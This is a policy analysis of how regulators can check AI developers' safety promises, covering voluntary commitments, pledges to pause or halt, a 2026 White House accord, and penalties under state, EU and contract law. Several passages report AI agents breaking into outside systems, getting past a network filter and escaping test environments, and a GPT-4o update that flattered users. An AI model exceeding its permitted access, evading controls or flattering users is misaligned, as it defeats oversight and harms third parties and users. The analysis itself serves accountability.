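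The correlations found for job applicants don't carry over to AI developers or systems. The estimate of 0.42 between structured interview scores and job performance rests on about 100 studies with nearly 8,000 participants, yet Sackett and colleagues describe it as 0.42 "plus or minus .24" because results differ so much between settings. A researcher would need about 47 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4, and about 194 for a correlation of 0.2. With six developers, only a correlation above about 0.8 would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

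A regulator also has too few past cases to score a developer's history by the method that works better for job applicants. Employers sometimes give applicants questionnaires about their past, known as biodata. When researchers scored the answers by checking which ones had gone with good performance, the scores had a correlation of 0.38 with performance. When they used their own judgement of which answers should count, the correlation was 0.22.

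As in a work-sample test for job applicants, a developer could be asked to show what it would do, for instance by running its release procedure on an invented test failure. However, people usually try their hardest when they know they are being watched. In the 1980s, trained observers scored US Army soldiers on tasks such as repairing a radio. Sackett and colleagues distinguish this maximum performance from what people typically do over a long period. A developer that handles a drill well has still shown that it can stop a release, but it might not do so when stopping would cost it money.

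Employers also rate everyone's work, whereas a regulator mainly worries about rare, serious failures. Suppose an interview score correlates at 0.4 with reliability, and the least reliable 2% of people would cause a serious incident. Among 1,000 applicants, 20 would cause one, and about 11 of those 20 would score in the lowest fifth. An employer that rejected that fifth would avoid more than half of the incidents. It would also turn away about 189 harmless applicants, but it could fill the jobs from the 800 who remain. If serious failures were equally rare among AI developers, a regulator that refused a release solely because of a score in the lowest fifth would be stopping a harmless developer about 17 times out of 18.

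## Checking what AI developers did with earlier promises

There are too few AI developers for a regulator to calculate how well their answers predict their conduct in general, but the regulator can check what each company promised earlier and what it did afterwards. By December 2026 the leading developers had been making public safety promises for more than three years. They had kept some, withdrawn others and reworded several more.

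The earliest large set of promises dates from 2023, when 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to red-team their own models (attack them in search of dangerous behavior), to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's controls.

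### What a compliance score measures

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

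Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team then resolved the disagreements. Two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time, so scoring the commitments took a good deal of judgement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams.

The study's main limitation is that it gave companies points only for published evidence, although only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it therefore got the same zero as one that didn't guard them at all. The 17% average shows how little companies disclosed about their security, and the true rate of compliance could be much higher.

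How much a score of zero shows depends on the promise. A company has a good reason to keep its security arrangements private, but no reason to hide a program that pays people for reporting flaws, because people have to know about the program to use it. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment, and those zeros are probably better evidence of inaction than the zeros for securing model weights. Even on security, at least one company's public documents satisfied each indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed something without making their weights easier to steal.

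Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got the points despite making no models that produce either. The eight that made such models averaged 84%. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

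The rubric also gives more credit for having a procedure than for carrying it out well. OpenAI received every point for red-teaming. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, relays a whistleblower's account that OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. Bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks. If asked whether they had bounty schemes, these companies could truthfully have said yes without mentioning that exclusion.

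The individual indicators suggest that companies mostly did what already suited them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements that counted as sharing information with the government, and only those two had tested for every risk the commitments named. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, so their results can't show whether signing changed anything. They recommend that companies report after six months what they did for each commitment, partly to establish what they would have done anyway.

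### A promise with a due date

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Their promise was easier to check than the White House commitments because the frameworks would be public and the deadline was fixed.

The evaluation organisation METR reported in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that 12 of the 20 signatories had published policies. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so their promises required little that was new. Of the other 17 signatories, 9 had published policies.

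One of the nine was xAI, which met the deadline with a draft and said it would release a revised version within three months. The revised version took about six months. Outsiders could see that xAI was late without access to the company, because xAI had named a document and a date.

Companies also reported on themselves. Three days before the French summit, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its voluntary commitments, describing work with outside testers including METR and Apollo Research. An update like this can establish that a company brought in testers, but readers need the testers' own reports to find out what they could examine and what they concluded.

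Other parts of the Seoul promise had no deadline, including the companies' agreement to be open about how they carried out their frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, several weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its promise. Google had called the first release experimental and maintained that it was honouring its commitments. Both readings were defensible because nobody had settled in 2024 whether the report had to come before an experimental release.

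The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would choose for itself. The strength of this promise therefore depended on what each company wrote in its framework and whether it later changed the text.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a pledge of this kind in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. The pledge specified both the action and the condition that would trigger it, so it didn't need a date.

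Part of the policy did seem to guide what the company later did. The policy called for stricter safeguards once a model crossed a threshold for helping people make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic kept its promise partly by reducing what the policy required. Days earlier, it had narrowed its security standard to exclude some threats from its own staff, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out.

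In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Anthropic mainly argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the strongest models. It also said that its thresholds were harder to assess than it had expected, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the plan's security requirements on its own.

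These may be good reasons for the new policy, but most of them were foreseeable in 2023. Competition in particular was already intense. The original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly, but not because of ordinary commercial rivalry. Someone could have asked Anthropic in 2023 what it would do if a competitor refused to pause, and an honest answer would have been more useful than the pledge itself.

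In Anthropic's defence, it announced and explained the change, so anyone relying on the old promise could find out that it no longer applied. They could not have done so if the company had kept the wording and ignored it. Anthropic abandoned the promise, but there is no clear evidence that it broke the promise first, because nobody outside the company established that the trigger had been met while the promise was in force.

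### Who decides that a model is critical

On 10 August 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as IBTimes UK reports in *Sanders Warns AI Bosses To 'Stand by Your Words' or Face Senate*. His letter quoted Anthropic's pledge, which the company had withdrawn more than five months earlier. It also quoted OpenAI's pledge to "halt further development" if a model's capabilities reached a "critical" threshold, and a similar pledge from Meta. "That moment is here," Sanders wrote, and he threatened Senate action if the companies did not respond.

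Sanders was relying on two words that the companies had defined for themselves. Under Meta's 2025 pledge, development stops if a model "is assessed" to have reached critical risk and the risk "cannot be mitigated". Meta decides whether both conditions are met, so it could agree with Sanders that a model was extremely dangerous and still continue if it decided it had found a way to reduce the danger.

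OpenAI's pledge to halt was also conditional. Its 2025 framework required a halt only until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet its standard for a critical model.

Its trigger was met within weeks of the letter. On 7 August, three days before Sanders wrote, OpenAI had said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, and had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as critical, and two days later it began releasing the model with restrictions on advanced cyber use, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and news reports at the time.

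Someone who read the pledge as Sanders did would have expected a longer stop. By its own reading, OpenAI kept its word, because it paused the work that lacked adequate controls and resumed once those controls were in place. The pledge did predict the kind of steps OpenAI took when it tightened its controls in August and classified the model as critical in September. It was a poor guide to whether the public would get the model, which is what most people would want to know from a promise to halt.

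### What made the companies pause in 2026

OpenAI held back other releases besides Astra that year. These decisions delayed its work and probably cost it money, so they look like better evidence of caution than a statement. But a company that stops after a public failure may have little choice.

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behavior) that prepared its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

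A second pause followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

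These events do not match the trigger in OpenAI's pledge, which was about how capable a model was. Someone could have predicted a pause from the break-in without reading the pledge, but not from the pledge alone.

Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after similar incidents, although OpenAI still had a pledge to halt and Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. This is what one would expect if the incidents influenced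 their decisions more than the promises did, but two companies are too few to settle the matter.

A pause forced by events is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of careful developers and 70% of hasty ones would pause after a break-in that made international news. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so a pause raises the probability that a developer is careful from 50% to only about 56%.

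The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain this way. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that OpenAI shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A hasty developer could have kept such results to itself and released the model anyway, so the decision reveals more about OpenAI than the earlier pauses do. However, it came only days after the September pause, when another incident would have been especially damaging.

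OpenAI appears to have taken a cautious step that it had never specifically promised. The step did not fulfil the pledge to halt, because that pledge depends on the "critical" threshold, which measures what a model can do, and the reported problem was how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved. A questioner who checked only whether OpenAI had kept its stated commitments would miss this step.

### The White House accord

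The incidents of the summer also produced a new set of promises. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. It runs to two pages. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
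- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding, and the signatories said they were committed to the measures whether or not a law required them.

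The original text lists actions but gives almost no details that would let an outsider check them. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it does not establish a common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may carry out an assessment or what makes an assessor independent. One company could commission a thorough audit and another a narrow one from a firm that helped design its controls, and both would have kept their commitments. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it, but her description of the gap matches the text.

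At their December meeting, the companies and the White House set some of the missing dates. Besides hiring an auditor, the companies are to form their internal teams and announce how they will introduce the monitoring controls by the end of 2026, according to CNA. These deadlines were weeks away when the companies agreed to them, so the first real test of the accord came after the meeting.

Two of the companies had already started on outside evaluation, which allows an unusually direct comparison. On 12 September, before the accord, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

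Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR, an outside evaluator, had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which examines biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

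OpenAI signed its four agreements a month later, and they gave evaluators much less than Altman had promised. thezvi describes short pilots, with limits on whom the evaluators can talk to and no access to the company's internal messaging. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehavior, but OpenAI agreed only to one focused on a single large training run. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They have reason to be hostile to the company, but OpenAI's published terms support their point about access.

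The two companies made nearly the same promise in the same month, so a questioner could not have used it to predict which would do more to keep it. They differed in the details they set later about who could see what and who controlled publication. Even Anthropic did not offer its eventual terms at the start. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. A questioner should ask for these terms when the company makes the promise.

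It is also hard to credit the accord with either arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both the accord and the earlier pledge, and says METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports in the previous year. OpenAI said its agreements supported its commitments under the accord, but it announced them the same week California sued the company over its safety record, as ITPro reports. The accord's effect will be easier to see at companies that had not already promised to bring in evaluators.

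The board committee may be the hardest part to judge from outside, because it can meet on time and receive every report without being able to stop a release. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and that he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. At Anthropic, which became a public company in November 2026, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors. Nobody has yet seen which side would prevail if the directors wanted to halt a profitable model.

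### Promises about how models will behave

To check whether a model behaves as intended, an auditor needs a statement of what the developer intends. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes one it calls a constitution. Both describe at length how a model should treat users, handle conflicting instructions and decide what to refuse. They are unusual commitments because a developer can train a model to follow a document but can't guarantee that every reply will comply, so it makes sense to measure how often the model departs from it.

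*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checks whether models follow their own developers' documents. The software takes a statement from a document, writes prompts that test it, and uses one of the developer's own models to judge whether the replies comply. The researchers tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. They presented passing this test as a minimum standard, since a model should at least satisfy a judge from the same company. The judge may share the tested model's faults, so it could miss some violations.

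Some departures from a developer's promises begin with flaws in the document that sets them out. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave twelve leading models scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate principles, such as being helpful to a business and being fair to its customers. The models' responses differed sharply in more than 70,000 cases. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as likely to all violate the company's Model Spec. High disagreement often indicated a contradiction or gap in the instructions. When two principles conflict and the document does not rank them, a developer can defend almost any reply as compliant.

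Newer models seem to follow the documents more closely. *How well do models follow their constitutions?* (2026), a post on the website LessWrong, reports tests of Claude models on 205 statements drawn from Anthropic's constitution, using an AI agent that tried over several turns to provoke violations. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, violated the statements in about 15% of tests, against about 2% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had not trained the older model on this constitution, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect of that training than of a developer getting better at keeping its promises. The rates also come from deliberately difficult conversations judged by another AI system, so they don't measure how often violations occur in everyday use.

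A developer can also write down a clear rule and fail to test for it. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against flattering users when the company released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that praised people's bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and acknowledged that its checks before release had not specifically measured flattery. Someone who had asked in March whether OpenAI's models were supposed to flatter users would have received a correct answer that did not help predict how the update would behave. A more useful question would have been which test would stop the release of a model that flattered users.

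### Whether specific promises were kept more often

The table sorts the main promises by whether they included a trigger, an action and a date. If an action did not depend on an event, the trigger column contains "none needed".

| Promise | Trigger | Action | Date | What happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House 2023: protect model weights | None needed | Named in general terms | None | Most companies published no evidence |
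| Anthropic 2023: pause if safety procedures fall behind | Named, judged by Anthropic | Pause or delay | None | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| Seoul 2024: publish a safety framework | None needed | Publish | February 2025 | 12 of 20 had published by March 2025 |
| xAI 2025: revise its draft framework | None needed | Publish | May 2025 | Published in August |
| OpenAI 2025: halt at "critical" | Named, judged by OpenAI | Halt until safeguards are specified | None | Paused some work, then released the model with restrictions |
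| Meta 2025: stop at "critical" | Named, judged by Meta | Stop | None | Depends on Meta's own assessment |
| Anthropic 2026: employee-level access for evaluators | None needed | Give access | None | METR started in October |
| OpenAI 2026: the same | None needed | Give access | None | Narrower pilots agreed in November |
| Accord: hire an external auditor | None needed | Hire | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |

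The record does not show that companies kept specific promises more often than vague ones. The promises with dates had mixed results, and the company that made the most detailed pledge about stopping withdrew it. There are too few promises here for a meaningful comparison, and several come from the same three or four companies. However, the dates and named actions clearly made failures visible.

That difference can mislead anyone who simply counts broken promises. Suppose companies keep 60% of both their specific and their vague promises. If outsiders notice 90% of the broken specific promises but only 20% of the broken vague ones, companies will appear to have kept 64% of their specific promises and 92% of their vague ones. A developer that made only vague promises would have a better reputation than one that made only specific ones. Wang and colleagues' method has the opposite bias, because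 it treats a lack of evidence as failure.

Specificity may still help to predict conduct, even though these cases are too few to show it. The study of election pledges found that governing parties usually did what they had promised, and those pledges were specific enough to check. But politicians and AI developers choose what to be specific about. Three of the Seoul signatories, for example, promised to publish frameworks that they already had. Before treating a kept promise as a sign of reliability, a questioner should find out what the company would have done without the promise.

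Promises that were reworded or withdrawn are the hardest to score. If a questioner counts a withdrawn promise as kept, a company can achieve a perfect record by cancelling each commitment just before it becomes inconvenient, but counting it as broken gives the company less reason to announce changes. Questioners would do better to record withdrawals separately and look at their timing. Others have much more time to respond when a company revises a threshold a year before any of its models comes near it than when it does so in the week of a release.

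## Attaching penalties to false answers and broken promises

When Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, it risked its reputation but faced no fine. A law or contract can attach a financial penalty to a false answer or a broken promise. If the penalty is large enough, it will deter some developers from giving false assurances, which makes the assurances that are given more informative.

### When a lie is worth telling

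In the release game, a hasty developer falsely promises to delay its model after a failed safety test because the truth would cost it approval. If it could later be fined for lying, it has a financial reason to lie only when:

gain from lying > probability of detection × penalty

The right-hand side is the expected penalty, which is part of the lying cost. "Detection" here means that someone notices the lie, proves it and persuades a court or regulator to impose the fine.

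If the maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, a developer with an assumed turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. Assuming a 20% chance of detection, and that a company caught lying pays the maximum, the expected penalty for lying is $120 million. That should deter a developer that would gain $100 million from approval, but not one that would gain $150 million.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. With the same 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty for one violation is $200,000. A company with a turnover of $20 billion takes in that much about every five minutes, and takes in $120 million in a little over two days.

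To see how this affects the promise, suppose also that hasty developers' gains from lying are spread evenly between zero and $400 million, that all careful developers promise to delay, and that the regulator initially sees a 50% chance that a developer is careful.

| Maximum fine | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Hasty developers deterred from lying | Likelihood ratio of a promise | Probability of a careful developer after a promise |
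|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $0 | 0% | 1 | 50% |
| $1 million | 20% | $200,000 | 0.05% | about 1 | about 50% |
| $600 million | 20% | $120 million | 30% | 1.4 | 59% |
| $600 million | 40% | $240 million | 60% | 2.5 | 71% |

The regulator in that game should approve only if it is more than two thirds confident. A $600 million fine makes the promise enough only if the chance of detection is above one third. A $1 million fine would deter only one hasty developer in 400, even if detection were certain.

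Mistaken fines could also deter careful developers. If a truthful developer had a 5% chance of paying the $600 million fine by mistake, and careful developers' gains from approval were spread in the same way, 7.5% of careful developers would rather stay silent. They would lose approval through no fault of their own, although a promise in the bottom row would be almost as informative as before (70% instead of 71%).

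Making a company hand back what it gained from a lie isn't enough on its own to deter lying. With a 20% chance of detection, the company keeps the gain four times out of five and otherwise ends up where it started. Adding this requirement to the $600 million fine, however, raises the gain needed to make lying profitable on average from $120 million to $150 million.

### When lies are costly but possible

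A developer reporting a safety score, unlike one answering the yes-or-no question, can exaggerate a little or a lot. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, modelled this by adding to Crawford and Sobel's game a cost of lying that rises with the size of the lie. The cost can come from penalties after occasional checks, such as a tax authority's audits of a random sample of taxpayers.

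Suppose a developer's true safety score is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the developer wants the regulator's estimate to be higher than the truth by *b*. Its loss is the square of the gap between the estimate it wants and the one it gets, plus *k* times the square of its exaggeration. In the equilibrium Kartik describes, developers with different scores in the lower range make different claims, and their exaggeration approaches *b*/*k* but never exceeds it. The regulator expects this exaggeration and subtracts it to work out their true scores. These developers still have to exaggerate, because the regulator would assume an honest report was inflated and mark it down.

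Developers near the top of the scale have little room to exaggerate, so they all claim a perfect score. With *b* at 0.1 and *k* at 1, developers exaggerate by up to 0.1, and in the simplest equilibrium about the top 14% claim a perfect score. Raising *k* to 5 cuts the exaggeration to at most 0.02 and the share claiming a perfect score to about 3%. As *k* approaches zero, very different developers make the same inflated claims, and as it becomes very large, nearly all tell the truth.

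A moderate penalty can therefore be useful even if it doesn't stop exaggeration, as long as the regulator knows roughly how much to subtract from the scores developers claim. But the regulator learns least about developers that claim a perfect score, and most developers seeking approval may do so. It could ask them for results on harder tests, where few developers could plausibly claim a perfect score.

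### A false statement and an abandoned promise

The calculation assumes that a developer's false answer can be proved false. This is easier for a statement about the present or past ("an outside evaluator tested this model") than for one about the future ("an outside evaluator will test our next model").

Perjury law covers only knowingly false statements made under oath, though in the United States knowingly lying to federal officials can be a crime even without an oath. Civil laws against deception often don't require proof of a deliberate lie, but they apply only to statements that were false or misleading when the company made them.

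A promise can fail that test if the speaker never meant to keep it. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, an English case from 1885, a company's directors borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to improve and expand the business. They actually wanted it to pay pressing debts. The court held them liable for deceit, and one judge said that a person's state of mind is a fact, so misrepresenting it is a misstatement of fact.

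Proving what a company intended is much harder if it later changed its mind. Suppose a developer promised an outside test in March, dropped the plan after a rival's release in August and released its own model in September. If it meant the promise in March, perjury and fraud law offer little remedy. To prove a lie, an investigator would need evidence such as a February email showing that the company had already decided against the test.

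The developer might still mislead the regulator by repeating the March promise after the August decision. A questioner can make this easier to prove by asking again just before the release, when the developer must confirm the promise or disclose the change. The questioner can also ask for present facts that support the promise, such as whether the developer has signed a contract with the evaluator and which executive can cancel it.

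A developer can be penalised for the change of plan itself only if it had a duty to do what it promised. A statute, a regulator's order or a contract can create that duty.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), all these developers must in effect answer a standing list of questions. Each must publish a frontier safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets risk thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

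The law bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, and whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a false assurance given honestly but carelessly could still break the law.

SB 53 also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to get an outside test before every release, skipping the test breaks the law even if nobody lied. But the developer can change its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, and the law sets no waiting period before it can act on the change. The developer in the earlier example could remove the promise in August and release the model in September.

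Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million. The law gives the attorney general some help detecting violations. When developers redact published documents, they must keep the removed information for five years. They also may not retaliate when employees responsible for handling serious risks report a violation. These employees are the most likely to know that a published assurance is false.

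Amendments to SB 53 lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. On the earlier assumptions, even a $10 million cap would have produced an expected penalty of only $2 million. OpenAI opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

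### New York and Illinois

Nobody can be fined under New York's RAISE Act until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's SB 53, including the ban on misleading statements and the duty to follow a published framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules.

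Large developers will need a current disclosure statement on file with that office to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Unless the office asks for more, the required contents are limited to matters such as company names, addresses, owners and contacts, which makes the statement a missed opportunity to question developers before a release. Developers that leave false information uncorrected face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

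An earlier version of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, would have imposed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. It would also have required annual independent audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The law's requirement for independent audits is due to start in 2028. An auditor doesn't have to wait for an accident or a whistleblower to check whether a developer followed its framework. But if an audit raised the chance of detection from 20% to 60%, the expected penalty under a $1 million cap would still be at most $600,000. Publicity from a bad audit might cost a large developer more.

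Federal legislation could supersede all three state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump has issued an order opposing state regulation of AI. Senate negotiators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). If adopted, this proposal would let a federal official question developers directly.

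### The EU AI Act

The European Commission already has such a power. Under the EU AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents and information, and it can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider that ignores a request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, the figure used in the earlier calculation, or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million applies to false information given to national authorities or to the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

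The Commission can fine model providers for negligence, so it doesn't have to prove that they lied. This gives a developer that doesn't know what its model can do a reason to find out, which a fine only for lying would not.

If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, the Act also lets it open a discussion with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers to reduce the risk. The provider in the earlier example would then still be bound by its promise if it changed its mind in August.

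The actual fine may be much smaller than the maximum, because the Commission must consider the seriousness and duration of the violation and keep the fine proportionate. If companies expected fines of a tenth of the maximum, the expected penalty in the example would fall from $120 million to $12 million.

### Consumer protection and securities law

General laws against deception cover safety statements that no AI statute requires. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, partly over what the company had said about its testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped.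 It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies.

The state has yet to prove any of this. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If the state proves its case, it will have relied mostly on statements about how OpenAI was already running its tests, which a court can compare with the company's records.

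The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). That is much less than SB 53's cap, but the number of violations can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson because the company had distributed so many misleading communications in marketing its surgical mesh. The attorney general also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. A court order to change may matter more than the fines, since a company that can afford a fine may treat it as a cost of doing business.

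The case also shows how hard it can be to get answers even with a subpoena. The attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In the complaint, the state says the company responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. However, the state says it did get OpenAI to admit losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

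The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook agreed to an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for allegedly violating the order. The order had turned Facebook's privacy assurances into duties, so the FTC no longer needed to show that the company had intended to break them from the start.

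Investors ask about safety because an accident or a halted release could reduce the value of their shares. Under securities law, a company that misleads them about something important can face lawsuits from shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Wilful violations can bring criminal fines of up to $25 million for a company and prison for individuals. In private lawsuits, a listed company is generally protected from liability for a forecast if it labelled the statement as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. That protection doesn't cover forecasts made in an initial public offering, when a company has a particularly strong reason to sound safe.

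### Contracts

A customer can write penalties into its contract with the developer. It can make the developer guarantee that a particular test took place and promise to repeat it before each major update, rather than accept a reassuring answer to a security questionnaire. The contract can also name the person who will check, let the customer cancel, and set a payment for a missed test.

A contract works best when a breach is easy to see. For example, a developer could deposit money with a third party and forfeit the money by releasing a model before an evaluator's report is published. Anyone can compare the two dates, so the chance of detecting a breach might be 95%. A deposit of about $126 million would then carry the same expected penalty as the $600 million fine with a 20% chance of detection. The developer would still have to let the evaluator publish an unfavourable report. Otherwise,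 it could meet the condition with a worthless one.

Courts in the United States generally refuse to enforce an agreed payment for breaking a contract if it is out of proportion to the customer's likely loss. Many customers would lose little if a developer skipped a test and nothing went wrong, so an ordinary contract may not support a penalty large enough to change a release decision. A government buying AI for its own departments has more bargaining power, because it can make the test a condition of a large purchase. Members of the public usually can't enforce either contract, and an answer at a legislative hearing normally isn't a contract.

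The table compares the main instruments as of December 2026. It leaves out Illinois because the state's audits, its main addition to the California approach, don't start until 2028.

| Instrument | Who asks | What the developer must answer | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | State, through standing requirements | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Attorney general; emergency services office for incidents | $1 million per violation |
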